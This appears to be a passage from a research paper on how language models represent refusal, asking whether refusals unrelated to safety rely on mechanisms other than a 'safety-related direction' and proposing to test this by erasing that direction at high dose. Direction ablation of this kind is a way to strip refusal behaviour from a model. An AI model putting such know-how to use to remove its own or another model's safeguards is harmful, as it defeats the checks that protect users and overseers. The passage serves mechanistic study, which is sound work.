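Refusals unrelated to safety may depend on signals other than the safety-related direction. When Wang and colleagues instructed models to refuse every request, even five directions did not reliably control those refusals. A model that refuses a very long prompt because it can no longer follow the task may also be using a different mechanism from one that refuses because the request is harmful. If so, the refusals that return on the falling side of a curve would differ in mechanism from those that disappeared on the rising side. Researchers could test this by erasing the safety-related direction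 at a high dose and seeing whether the returning refusals disappear.
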